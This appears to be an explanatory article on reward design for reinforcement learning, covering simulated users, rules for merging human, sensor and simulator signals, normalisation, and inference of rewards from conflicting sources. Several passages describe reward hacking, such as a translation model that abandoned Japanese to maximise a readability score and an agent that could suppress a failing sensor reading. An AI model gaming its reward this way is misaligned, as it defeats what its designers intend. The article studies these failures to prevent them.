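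Such cooperation makes the agent's work easier. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers and in up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models playing the customer than with humans. Four models built to imitate people or play characters produced lower rates, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the role instructions.

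The researchers also asked GPT-5.1 to rate the agent on the survey that people had completed. Its ratings were higher than people's by 1.11 points on a three-point scale for how human the agent seemed, and by 0.83 points on a five-point scale for willingness to use it again. But its ratings of whether the agent had completed the task were slightly harsher than people's.

Telling the simulator to behave more like a person did not solve the problem. In a trial on 50 tasks, the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but the share of turns in which it expressed uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for humans. Its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

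The human side of the comparison has limits too. The participants were people in the United States acting out someone else's problem, and a customer whose own flight is at stake might be even less patient. Only three people attempted each task. The measures of behaviour also rely on matching words and patterns, so they can misread what a customer meant. These limits seem unlikely to explain the whole difference in success rates, but the size of the difference could change with other groups or kinds of task.

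### What a reward model would learn from simulated ratings

If a simulated rater scores every answer too high by the same amount, it does no harm to a reward model trained on comparisons, because only the gaps between scores matter. But if it overrates some answers more than others, it can reverse a preference. Suppose people would give 2 points to a friendly reply that doesn't solve the problem and 3 points to a curt reply that does. A simulated rater that adds 1.5 points only for friendliness would give the friendly reply 3.5 and the curt reply 3, and so prefer the reply that doesn't solve the problem.

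The averages that Zhou and colleagues report can't show how often such reversals happen. But GPT-5.1 rated the agent's manner too high and its results slightly too low, so a reward model trained on these ratings might well give too much weight to manner. Even if every rating is too high by the same amount, this causes errors when engineers use the ratings as absolute scores. For example, if a rating of 4 or more counts as a success, adding a point to every rating turns some failures into successes.

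A program that checks the result is not a simple replacement. In the same experiment, human customers considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's automatic check had failed. They also judged 33% of those it had passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. (The version of the benchmark they used has known faults in its tasks and checks, which may account for some of this.)

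Simulated users can mislead training even if their ratings are perfect. If simulated customers always state their name, order number and wishes at once, an agent trained with them is unlikely to learn to ask for this information. Such unrealistic behavior is a form of the reward gap, and it also affects hindsight simulation, where the simulated customer decides what to buy. If that customer trusts the assistant more or less than a real one would, the simulated consequences follow from purchases a real customer would not make.

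Researchers are trying to build better simulated users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that developers still mostly train assistants with ordinary language models playing the user, despite growing evidence that these models are predictable and overly cooperative. *MIMESIS* (2026) presents a purpose-built simulator trained on human conversations and with reinforcement learning on 13 patterns of realistic behaviour. Across eight environments, agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user when both were tested with nine unfamiliar user models. This shows the agents had learned more than how to please one simulator. But all nine test users were also simulated and may share habits that people lack.

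Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people complete a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, from every domain. Developers could check a reward model in the same way by asking people to compare some of the pairs of conversations that the simulated users judged. Comparing average ratings would be less informative, because it could show that simulated users rate every conversation too high by the same amount, which does no harm, yet miss the pairs in which they prefer the wrong answer.

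## How can several signals be turned into one reward?

Reinforcement learning needs one number for each rollout, but an attempt at the drawer task may come with three. Suppose a person rates two attempts from 0 to 1, a sensor on the middle drawer records success (1) or failure (0), and a simulator replays the actions and scores the result from 0 to 1, based mostly on smooth movement. In this invented example, rollout A opens the middle drawer a little clumsily and gets 0.7 from the person, 1 from the sensor and 0.8 from the simulator. Rollout B opens the upper drawer very neatly. The person overlooks the mistake and gives it 0.8, the sensor records 0, and the simulator gives it 0.95. Two of the three sources score the wrong attempt higher, so what the robot learns depends on how the scores are combined.

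### Four rules and two rollouts

The table shows the results of applying four kinds of rule to this pair, where h is the human rating, m is the sensor measurement and s is the simulator score.

| Rule | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | (h + m + s)/3 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Weighted sum, unequal weights | 0.5h + 0.1m + 0.4s | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Product | h · m · s | 0.56 | 0 |
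| Limit on the sensor | (h + s)/2, provided that m = 1 | 0.75 | rejected |
| Gate, with weights chosen for this task | 0.2h + 0.6m + 0.2s | 0.90 | 0.35 |

Developers usually combine the signals in a weighted sum, R = w₁h + w₂m + w₃s, and normally fix the weights before training, as *SAW* (2026) notes. A high score on one signal can then make up for a low score on another. With weights of 0.5 for the human rating and 0.1 for the sensor, raising the human rating by 0.2 adds as much reward as opening the right drawer.

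A product is high only when every score is good, because one score near zero pulls the whole reward down. If the sensor fails to register that a drawer opened, the attempt gets zero reward, whereas the equal-weight sum would still give rollout A 0.5. The product also gives zero to every attempt that fails the sensor test, so a weak policy can't learn which failures came close. A designer can reduce both problems by counting a failed reading as, say, 0.02 instead of 0.

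Another approach is to maximise some signals subject to limits on others:

maximise E[(h + s)/2] subject to E[m] ≥ c

This limit applies to the policy's average, so with c = 0.9 the robot may still open the wrong drawer in one attempt out of ten. Training algorithms often convert the limit into an adjustable bonus, λ(E[m] − c), and raise λ while the policy breaks the limit. Rollout B leads A by 0.125 on the average of the other two signals, so A overtakes B once λ exceeds 0.125. In effect, the algorithm finds the sensor's weight, but someone still has to choose c.

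In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) study how an agent should repair a computer system it has damaged. Their goal is the repair that people rate most highly among those that leave the system in a safe state. They assume that a classifier correctly identifies safe states, so any mistake in the classifier would also be a mistake in the safety requirement.

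Designers can also apply a limit to each rollout, as in the table, and give one reward only if another passes a threshold. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared this with adjusting weights. They trained a language model to answer maths problems correctly in at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right, and halving the weight on length hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit. When they instead gave the length reward only for correct answers, accuracy on problems from AIME, a maths competition, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%. The share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%, compared with 85.6% before training.

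A gate chooses the weights from the context x, such as the instruction given to the robot:

R = g₁(x)h + g₂(x)m + g₃(x)s

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. For a task such as wiping the front of the cabinet, the gate could give the drawer sensor a weight of zero. Within any single task, though, the rule is still a weighted sum, and weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 for the drawer task would again rank rollout B first.

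Some evidence suggests that fixed weights fit people's judgements poorly. Li and colleagues collected 1,130 comparisons between plans for repairing damage. Good communication with the user influenced people's choices more in scenarios about mental-health support than in those about social media. But two people judging the same pair agreed only slightly more often than chance, so some of the variation probably comes from differences between people.

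### Merging scores or training several heads

All these rules merge finished scores. A single network can also learn from every source, with a separate output head and loss for each:

loss = v₁L(human) + v₂L(sensor) + v₃L(simulator)

Robometer's three-part loss is an example of this kind. The weights v control how strongly each source shapes the layers that the heads share. They differ from the weights w in a merged reward, which set how much each source counts in what the policy is trained to maximize. Raising v₂ may make the network better at predicting the sensor reading, but it doesn't make that reading count for more in the reward. The network still has three outputs, so engineers must merge them with one of the rules above or use only one as the reward.

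Labels from one source can improve predictions about another when both are used to train a shared model. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains one head on overall preferences and another on ratings of separate attributes. It reports that the attribute ratings made the preference head more robust to reward hacking, and that the preferences helped the attribute head perform well with limited data.

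### Why scale matters

The equal-weight result depends on all three signals using a scale from 0 to 1. If the person rates the same attempts out of 10, A gets 7 and B gets 8. The averages become 2.93 for A and 2.98 for B, so changing the units reverses the decision.

Learned reward models can differ in scale even more than this. *reward-lens* (2026) examined two openly available language reward models and found that the score gap between a better and a worse answer was typically 4 to 10 units for Skywork-Reward and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. If an engineer adds the two scores with a weight of 0.1 on Skywork-Reward and 0.9 on ArmoRM, the smallest typical Skywork-Reward gap still contributes 0.4, while the largest typical ArmoRM gap contributes only 0.09.

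Putting every signal on the same range doesn't fully solve this, because a signal's influence depends on how much it varies between the attempts that training compares. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive the effect for GRPO, the method that compares a group of attempts at the same task. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

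σᵢ / σ

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that reward and σ is the standard deviation of the total. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy learns almost entirely from the second.

In a weighted sum, a signal's influence depends on its spread as well as its weight. Suppose that across the drawer attempts, human ratings have a standard deviation of 0.05 and sensor readings have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the ratings get a weight of 0.5 and the readings a weight of 0.1, their weighted standard deviations are 0.025 and 0.05, so the sensor has twice the influence of the human ratings despite having a fifth of the weight.

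Combining rewards can go badly wrong. Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. With plain GRPO, average readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model first avoided difficult Japanese words, then eventually stopped writing Japanese and rewrote the English in simpler English, which got a very high score from the readability formula.

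### Normalisation and its side effects

Plain GRPO adds up the rewards and then normalises the total. The usual remedy is to normalise each reward first, with its own mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ within the group, and then add:

A = Σ wᵢ(rᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ

In the translation experiment, this raised accuracy slightly, to 0.66, and readability to 0.69. GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, preferred the new model's translations over the original model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for a model trained with plain GRPO. *PackFlow* (2026), which trains a model to predict the structure of molecular crystals, uses the same method for simulated outcomes, because its rewards from computed energies and forces differ in scale.

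Liu and colleagues give another reason to normalise first. Suppose a model makes two attempts at a task, each scored by two yes-or-no tests, and the first attempt fails both. Plain GRPO gives the attempts advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second passes one test or both. Normalising each reward first gives −1.41 and 1.41 when it passes both, so the better attempt is reinforced more strongly. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools, normalising first raised accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs. These gains are modest, but only leaving out the division by the standard deviation was much worse, and the model never learned the required format.

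Normalising each signal can exaggerate trivial differences. If eight attempts are nearly identical and their human ratings range only from 0.70 to 0.72, dividing by the tiny standard deviation makes these differences as large as those in a group whose ratings range from 0 to 1. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator to stabilise signals that barely vary, but this helps only if the constant is large compared with the spread.

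Normalisation also discards severity. Suppose one of eight attempts breaks a safety rule. With the usual sample standard deviation, its normalised safety score is −2.47 whether the original penalty was 1 point for a scratch or 100 points for an injury. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training agents to support dementia care, notes that rare violations still get a large negative advantage. It also lists as a limitation that safety becomes one of five normalised channels. A designer who considers safety more important than the other four must set that priority again through the weights or a limit.

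If the original scales were deliberate, engineers can keep them. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) centres each signal but divides them all by one common factor, which keeps the ratios between their scales. This is sensible for penalties in known units, but it also preserves accidental differences in scale.

Researchers disagree about whether every signal should have equal influence. *DVAO* (2026) gives more weight to signals that vary more within a group, on the grounds that they are more informative and that signals with little variation are mostly noise. That seems right for a sensor that separates successes from failures but wrong for a careless rater whose scores vary at random, and variance alone can't distinguish the two.

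*SAW* compares signals by their standard deviation divided by their mean. This ratio doesn't depend on the units, but it does depend on where zero lies. The ratio works for a pass rate, but a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero, and adding 100 to every score would make the signal appear almost constant.

### Transforming scores before adding them

Normalising a score changes its scale but not its shape. In 2024, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed changing the shape as well. They replace each Bradley–Terry score r with

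u = log σ(r − r_ref)

where σ is the logistic function and r_ref is the score of a reference answer that is good enough. The quantity inside the logarithm is the probability p that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities:

u₁ + u₂ = log(p₁ · p₂)

So the sum of the transformed scores behaves like a product. It represents the probability that an answer is good in both respects, if the two judgements are independent for any given answer.

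Suppose people would prefer one answer to each of the helpfulness and harmlessness references 90% of the time. They would prefer a second answer to the helpfulness reference only 45% of the time, but to the harmlessness reference 99% of the time. The raw Bradley–Terry scores add up to the same total for both answers. With the transformed scores and a KL coefficient of 1, training favours the first, more balanced answer by a factor of 1.8.

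The transformation also limits the gain from improving an already good answer. Raising the probability of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes an answer about ten times as likely under the raw score, but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed one. A learned reward model probably can't distinguish such answers reliably, so the smaller increase seems safer.

Wang and colleagues tested the method by training a small chatbot to be both helpful and harmless. An answer won if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the original chatbot's median on both measures. The transformed sum won more often than the best of nine weighted sums at every level of KL divergence. But the larger model had learned from the same human comparisons, so it may share some of their errors.

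The reference answers act as the weights, because a signal with a low reference soon stops adding much reward, and training then concentrates on the other signals. For harmlessness, a refusal such as "I can't answer that" was a natural reference. For helpfulness, the researchers had to estimate a separate reference for each prompt from 64 sampled answers, because applying the curve with one fixed reference for every prompt gave worse results than the raw score when they trained for helpfulness alone.

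### A learned gate, and checks added to it

Another group published a learned gate in the same year. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM in three steps:

1. They took an existing Bradley–Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters, froze it, and added a layer that predicts 19 ratings, such as helpfulness, correctness, safety and code style.
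2. Most of these ratings rose with the length of the answer. They subtracted enough of the predicted verbosity from each one to remove this correlation on a reference dataset.
3. They trained a small gate network on pairs of answers, with the Bradley–Terry loss, to choose 19 weights for each prompt.

The gate reads only the prompt, so an answer can't change the weights that apply to it. If the gate also read the answer, a policy trained with reinforcement learning could learn to write answers that switch off the criteria they fail.

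On RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, ArmoRM scored 89.0. The reward model it started from scored 83.6, and a model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. The gains over the starting model were largest on reasoning and difficult chat questions, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell slightly. The researchers don't compare the gate with fixed weights, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the gate and how much from the 19 ratings.

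ArmoRM learned all its criteria from ratings and had no means of checking a fact. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, added such checks to its score:

R = λ · preference + Σ wᵢ · checkᵢ

A language model first reads the instruction and decides which checks apply. The factual check finds claims where two answers differ and gathers evidence about them. The other check tests requirements such as a maximum length by writing a short program and running it on the answer.

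Adding checks run by GPT-4o mini to ArmoRM raised average accuracy across three benchmarks from 56.5% to 72.5%. Much of this gain came from the checking procedure, not just from adding a second model's judgment. When the researchers replaced the factual check with a direct score from GPT-4o mini, accuracy fell from 73.1% to 54.0% on RM-Bench, one of the two benchmarks that include questions of factual correctness. Choosing the right check every time would have raised RM-Bench accuracy to 76.7%.

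They then used the scores to pick better and worse answers for training a 7-billion-parameter language model. Picking answers with ArmoRM alone lowered the model's accuracy on trivia questions from 54.8% to 51.6%. Including the checks raised it slightly, from 54.8% to 55.3%, and the model also followed instructions better.

Peng and colleagues set every weight to 1.0, but the signals had far from equal influence. The checks range from 0 to 1, while *reward-lens* measured typical ArmoRM gaps of at most 0.10. The preference score therefore probably decided the result mainly when the checks were about equal. That may be a good arrangement, but it isn't apparent from the nominal weights.

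### Ranking answers within a verifier's groups

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues made this order of priority explicit in *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025). They compared a rule-based verifier with a reward model on 750 answers to maths problems that are hard to check automatically. The best verifier accepted 68.4% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. The reward model, with a low threshold, accepted 91.7% of the correct answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones. Their method, HERO, therefore uses the verifier to divide the answers into two groups and the reward model only to rank answers within each group.

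Let q be an answer's position between the lowest reward-model score in its group (0) and the highest (1). Then

R = −α + 2αq if the verifier rejects the answer

R = 1 − β + 2βq if the verifier accepts it

With α = β = 0.05, rejected answers get a reward between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. If the sensor were the verifier in the drawer task, rollout B would get at most 0.05 and rollout A at least 0.95, however highly a reward model scored B's neat movements. If every attempt failed, the robot could still learn from the reward model's ranking of the failures, whereas with the sensor alone it would have nothing to learn from.

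Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on 2,000 easily checked problems, with the following results.

| Source of reward | Accuracy on easily checked tests | Accuracy on hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Verifier only | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |

Simple weighted sums of the two signals reached only 55.9% to 58.7% on the easily checked tests, so the reward model added almost nothing when it could override the verifier. HERO also gave more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores varied widely, which added 1.2 points on the same tests. Its lead was smaller after training on 2,000 hard-to-check problems, when it beat the better single signal by only about two points on both kinds of test.

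Under this method, a correct answer that the verifier wrongly rejects will still score far below every accepted answer. The narrow range also offers less protection than it seems to. When the verifier rejects a whole group, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would magnify differences of a few hundredths, so the reward model's ranking would influence the policy as strongly as a mixture of successes and failures would.

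### When a signal is missing

Few rollouts will have all three scores. A simulator might score thousands of rollouts and a sensor hundreds, while people have time for a few dozen.

Counting a missing score as zero lowers an attempt's reward just because it wasn't measured. Without a sensor reading, rollout A would get an equal-weight score of 0.50, less than the 0.58 that B gets with a sensor reading that shows failure. Averaging only the available scores can instead raise the reward when a score is missing. Without its sensor reading, B's average rises to 0.875, above A's 0.83. An agent that could keep the sensor from recording a failure would get a higher reward by doing so.

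A network with several heads avoids this choice, because each head can learn from whatever labels exist:

loss = Σ aₖ(r̂ₖ − yₖ)²

Here yₖ is the label from source k, r̂ₖ is the head's prediction, and aₖ is 1 if the label exists and 0 if it doesn't. ArmoRM's developers used this kind of loss because its 19 ratings came from eight datasets, and each example had ratings from only one of them. They first rescaled all the ratings to between 0 and 1. They kept similar ratings separate, such as helpfulness as judged by human annotators and by GPT-4, because the judges had followed different instructions.

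After training, every head makes a prediction for every rollout, so the merging rule always has three inputs. If the sensor head predicts 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, the equal-weight scores are 0.80 and 0.62, close to the scores from real readings. Where a real reading exists, engineers can use it instead of the prediction.

A check that doesn't apply needs different treatment from one whose result is missing. Peng and colleagues leave irrelevant checks out of the sum. This is harmless when training compares answers to the same instruction, because the same checks apply to all of them.

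The number of labels from each source also matters. With 5,000 simulator scores and 50 human ratings, a loss that adds up all the errors will mostly train the shared layers to predict the simulator's scores. Averaging the loss separately for each source gives the human ratings the same total weight as the simulator scores, but the network may then memorise the 50 ratings.

The labels are also missing systematically. Sensor readings come only from the real robot, so the sensor head has to predict readings for simulated attempts without ever having seen a labelled one. Engineers can partly test these predictions by replaying some real attempts in the simulator. For each replay, the sensor head should predict the reading that the real sensor recorded, at least where the simulator reproduces the movement correctly.

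## What should the reward model do when its sources disagree?

Rollout B, the neat attempt on the wrong drawer, got high scores from the person and the simulator, but the sensor recorded a failure. The equal-weight rule gave it a reward of 0.58. An attempt that all three sources scored at 0.58 would earn the same reward, so merging the scores hides the disagreement. This wastes useful information, because a disagreement that large is a good reason to look at the attempt again. Another approach treats each score as evidence about what the designers want and tracks how much doubt remains.

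### Feedback as a choice among options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a formula for reading very different kinds of feedback as evidence of this sort. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice that a person made from a set of options, where better options are more likely but not certain:

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

Here r is the candidate reward function, c is the option the person chose, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The function ψ, called the grounding, translates an option into robot behaviour, because r can score only behaviour. The number β describes how reliably people pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at very large β they almost always choose the best. With two rollouts as the options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

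The formula also covers feedback that doesn't look like a choice at all.

| Feedback | Options the person had | Behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every rollout the person could have shown | The rollout itself |
| Switching the robot off | Press the switch or leave it alone | Stopping on the spot, or carrying on as planned |
| An instruction such as "Avoid the rug" | Every instruction the person might have given | Any path that fits the instruction, all equally likely |
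| A hand-written reward | Every reward the designer might have written | What the robot does in the training environments when it optimises that reward |
| The state of a room | Every state the room could be in | What people must have done to leave it that way |

In the last row, an untrodden carpet is evidence that people avoid walking on it, although nobody gave the robot any feedback.

A sensor or simulator can enter the calculation through a designer's choice of how to use it. In the hand-written reward, a designer chose the 54 mm test for the drawer sensor, presumably because it led to good behaviour on the cabinets where they tried it. If so, the test is strong evidence about those cabinets and weaker evidence about a cabinet whose drawers slide open when the robot bumps into it.

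### Multiplying the evidence

If two pieces of feedback are independent once the true reward is fixed, their probabilities multiply:

P(r | c₁, c₂) ∝ P(r) · P(c₁ | r) · P(c₂ | r)

P(r) is the probability of the reward function before any feedback, and ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to one.

Suppose that only two reward functions are possible (the numbers here are invented). The "right drawer" reward gives 1 for the middle drawer and −1 for the upper one. The "neatness" reward gives 1 for neat movement and −1 for clumsy movement. Standing still earns 0 under both. A viewer prefers rollout B, which is neat but opens the upper drawer, to rollout A, which is clumsy but opens the middle one. With β = 1, the probability of this choice is 0.12 under the right-drawer reward and 0.88 under the neatness reward.

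Later, a user switches the robot off as it reaches neatly for the upper drawer. The switch-off has a probability of 0.73 under the right-drawer reward and 0.27 under the neatness reward. If the two rewards started out equally likely, the products are 0.087 and 0.237. The neatness reward is therefore now 73% likely, and some doubt is sensible because the sources disagree.

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot arm that has to balance efficiency, distance from a table and distance from a person. They started with 1,371 possible weightings of the three. A hand-written reward that worked in two training environments ruled out many of them, but some of the rest produced bad paths in two new environments. After one improved path and one comparison, every remaining weighting produced the right path in all four environments.

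All this feedback came from a single known set of weights, so no two pieces could conflict. The researchers also treated each piece as a strict constraint, which amounts to an infinite β. Under that rule, one mistaken comparison could have permanently eliminated the correct weights.

### A wrong model of the person

Now suppose the viewer's camera doesn't show which drawer moved. The viewer picks the neater rollout whatever the true reward is, so the choice is no evidence about drawers. A reward model that assumes the viewer saw everything will still use probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88. After ten such comparisons and one use of the off switch, its odds in favour of the neatness reward are about 180 million to one. With a correct model of the viewer, the ten comparisons would have had no effect, and the off switch alone would have made the right-drawer reward 73% likely.

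Jeon and colleagues warn that if the robot's model of the person is wrong, the robot may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand. Their independence assumption is also doubtful because, as they point out, someone who switches a robot off has also decided not to correct it or give it an instruction at that moment. They propose treating that decision as a further choice with its own probability.

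A better model of people would help, but nobody has a complete one. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may mention toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to cake in weak moments. A system that learns from her words will confidently conclude that she prefers toast, and one that learns from her behaviour that she prefers cake. At least one is wrong, and the data don't show which.

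### Four flights

In the other example, an assistant has to book a flight for Alice. She says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually chosen cheaper ones. The assistant represents each piece of evidence as a pair of weights, with one weight per dollar and one per hour. Her statement gives [−1, −9], and her past choices give [−9, −1]. The table shows each flight's score under each pair and under their average, [−5, −5]. The last column shows how much an hour must be worth to Alice for that flight to be her best choice.

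| Flight | Her statement | Her past choices | Average | Best if an hour is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | **−18** | −50 | Under $0.25 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | **−35** | $0.25 to $1.33 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 | $1.33 to $3 |
| $9, 1 hour | **−18** | −82 | −50 | Over $3 |

The two sources rank opposite extremes first, and averaging them gives the $2 flight, which neither ranked first. That flight may well suit Alice. Her true preference could lie between the two extremes, in which case any of the four flights might be right.

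Multiplying probabilities gives the same answer as averaging, but with far more confidence than is justified. A standard version, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues use for comparison, assumes that each source reports the true weights plus random noise from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The product is a narrower bell curve centred on [−5, −5], with a standard deviation of 0.71. This gives the $2 flight a 92% probability of being best and the $6 flight almost 8%. The two flights that the evidence pointed to have a combined probability of less than 1 in 100,000.

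The width of that curve depends only on the assumed noise, so the assistant is exactly as confident when the sources flatly contradict each other as it would be if both had reported [−5, −5]. The conflict is evidence that at least one noise assumption was wrong, but the calculation doesn't use it.

A more doubtful assistant might still book the same flight, but it would have more reason to ask Alice first. If it considers [−1, −9] and [−9, −1] equally likely and has to book at once, the $2 flight has the highest expected score, −35. If it can ask Alice first, it can book a flight that scores −18 whichever answer she gives, so asking raises its expected score by 17 points. An assistant that uses the narrow bell curve expects to gain only about 0.1 points from the same question, so it won't ask if it assigns even a small penalty to bothering Alice.

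### Retreating to a broader distribution

Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore want conflict between sources to widen the range of rewards that the agent considers possible. They set out four properties that this wider distribution should have:

- It includes every mixture of the sources' weights, in case each source is right about some features and wrong about others.
- It includes the trade-offs between those of the two sources, such as the ones that favour the middle flights.
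- Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, the distribution recommends that behaviour too.
- The behaviour that each source recommends comes up about equally often, so that neither dominates merely because its numbers are larger.

No method can fully achieve all of these. Including more mixtures of the sources' rewards protects against more kinds of error, but it also adds rewards that favor behavior neither source favors.

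The paper's own method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes behaviour instead of weights. It picks a random share, say 30%, and simulates a batch of rollouts in which that share comes from an agent optimising one source's reward and the rest from an agent optimising the other's. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, to look for a single reward that would explain the whole batch. Repeating this with many random shares builds up the distribution over rewards.

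The method guarantees that an agent following any reward in the distribution will do no worse, by the true reward, than if it followed the worse of the two sources. But this guarantee holds only in the environment where the simulation took place, as the flight example shows. If a customer books the cheapest flight half the time and the shortest flight the other half, a reward that explains those choices must rank both flights above the two middle ones, which is impossible if its weights penalise both price and duration. The inferred reward must therefore give higher scores to higher prices and longer journeys. If an airline then added a $10 flight that took ten hours, an agent following that reward would choose it.

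A variant called MIRD-IF also simulates agents that optimise mixtures of the two sources' weights. In the flight example, the mixtures are [−1, −1] and [−9, −9], and agents optimising either one choose the $2 flight. Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend this variant when including the true reward matters most, such as when the agent will move to a new environment.

### What caution costs

They tested the methods in a small grid world where an agent can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into either cake or avocado toast. None of these steps can be undone. At each point the agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

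Q(a) − λ · E[max(Q_r(nothing) − Q_r(a), 0)]

Q(a) is the return the agent expects after action a. Q_r(a) is the return still available after that action if the true reward is r, and "nothing" means doing nothing. The expectation covers all the rewards in the distribution, so the second term penalises actions that would lower the return available under some reward the agent still considers possible. The penalty has no effect on reversible actions, and λ sets the penalty's size.

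| Method | One source favours cake, the other toast, and both mildly like pasta | Both sources favour cake |
|---|---|---|
| Add the two rewards | Makes cake or toast | Makes cake |
| Multiply bell curves | Keeps the flour | Makes no cake |
| MIRD | Makes dough, then waits | Makes cake |
| MIRD-IF | Keeps the flour | Makes cake |

Whether the agent should make dough in the middle column depends on how the sources could be wrong. If one source is right and the other is wrong, Alice wants cake or toast, so dough is useful progress. If each source has overrated its favourite food, she may want pasta, and making dough uses up the flour. The researchers therefore count making dough as a success under the first assumption and a failure under the second.

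The bell curves, which were far too narrow in the flight example, are too wide here. The sources gave cake weights of 1 and about 0.1, which produces a bell curve with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71. That leaves about a 22% probability that Alice dislikes cake, which is enough to stop the agent from baking one even though both sources gave cake a positive weight.

A third test weakened the preference for cake to see whether a strong preference for toast would override it. The agent that added the rewards always made toast. The two MIRD methods were the best at making dough and then waiting, but they sometimes did nothing because inverse reinforcement learning had occasionally given dough a negative weight.

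Each result comes from five runs in a tiny world with known rules, two sources, and rewards that are simple weighted sums. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say that generating the distribution for a realistic task could require more resources than is practical. They also didn't test an agent that asks questions, although a broad distribution should help such an agent most, since an agent with no one to answer it can only wait or guess when in doubt.

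### Acting first and correcting the reward later

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, suggest letting the agent act and then adjusting its reward according to how satisfied the user is. They argue that when experts judge a plan before anyone has tried it, the agent is limited to strategies the experts already appreciate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences such as a resting heart rate, an exam result, or a user's report that a cake tasted good.

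In their sketch, a neural network reads the agent's dealings with both the user and the environment and outputs a single reward. For the goal "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. For "help me learn Spanish", it might use exam results. This resembles a gate that chooses weights from the context, but the user's later satisfaction also trains the network. Silver and Sutton describe the result in words as a two-level optimisation, which we can write as

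upper level: choose φ to maximise E[U(π_φ)]

lower level: π_φ is the policy that maximises E[R_φ(τ)]

where φ stands for the adjustable parameters of the reward network, R_φ(τ) is the reward it gives to a rollout, and U is the satisfaction that users report. The lower level can run constantly, because the signals are plentiful. The upper level needs people, so it changes slowly, and they hope that a small amount of human data will support a large amount of learning without people.

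The proposal ranks the user's satisfaction above measured signals, so when the two disagree, the signals lose influence. Suppose a fitness assistant starts by rewarding only steps. After a month the user walks twice as far but sleeps badly and reports being miserable. The upper level then shifts some of the weight from steps to sleep. The step count was accurate, so a better pedometer would not have helped.

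Their paper is an essay without experiments, and the sketch takes up only a few paragraphs. It leaves several things open:

- how to calculate which change to φ would raise satisfaction, when testing a change means training a policy on it and waiting for users to react;
- how often to update the reward, and how to weigh a pleased reaction today against a complaint next year;
- what reward the agent should follow before it has any feedback;
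- whose satisfaction counts when an agent affects several people;
- what prevents the agent from working on the user's ratings instead of the user's fitness.

Some recent systems do parts of this. *Synergy* (2026) describes an agent that infers a reward with several components from users' later messages in a conversation, since the consequences of an action may take a while to show. The agent also estimates its confidence in each inferred reward and makes smaller updates when the feedback is unclear. However, these updates change its estimates of how useful its stored experiences are, not the definition of its reward.

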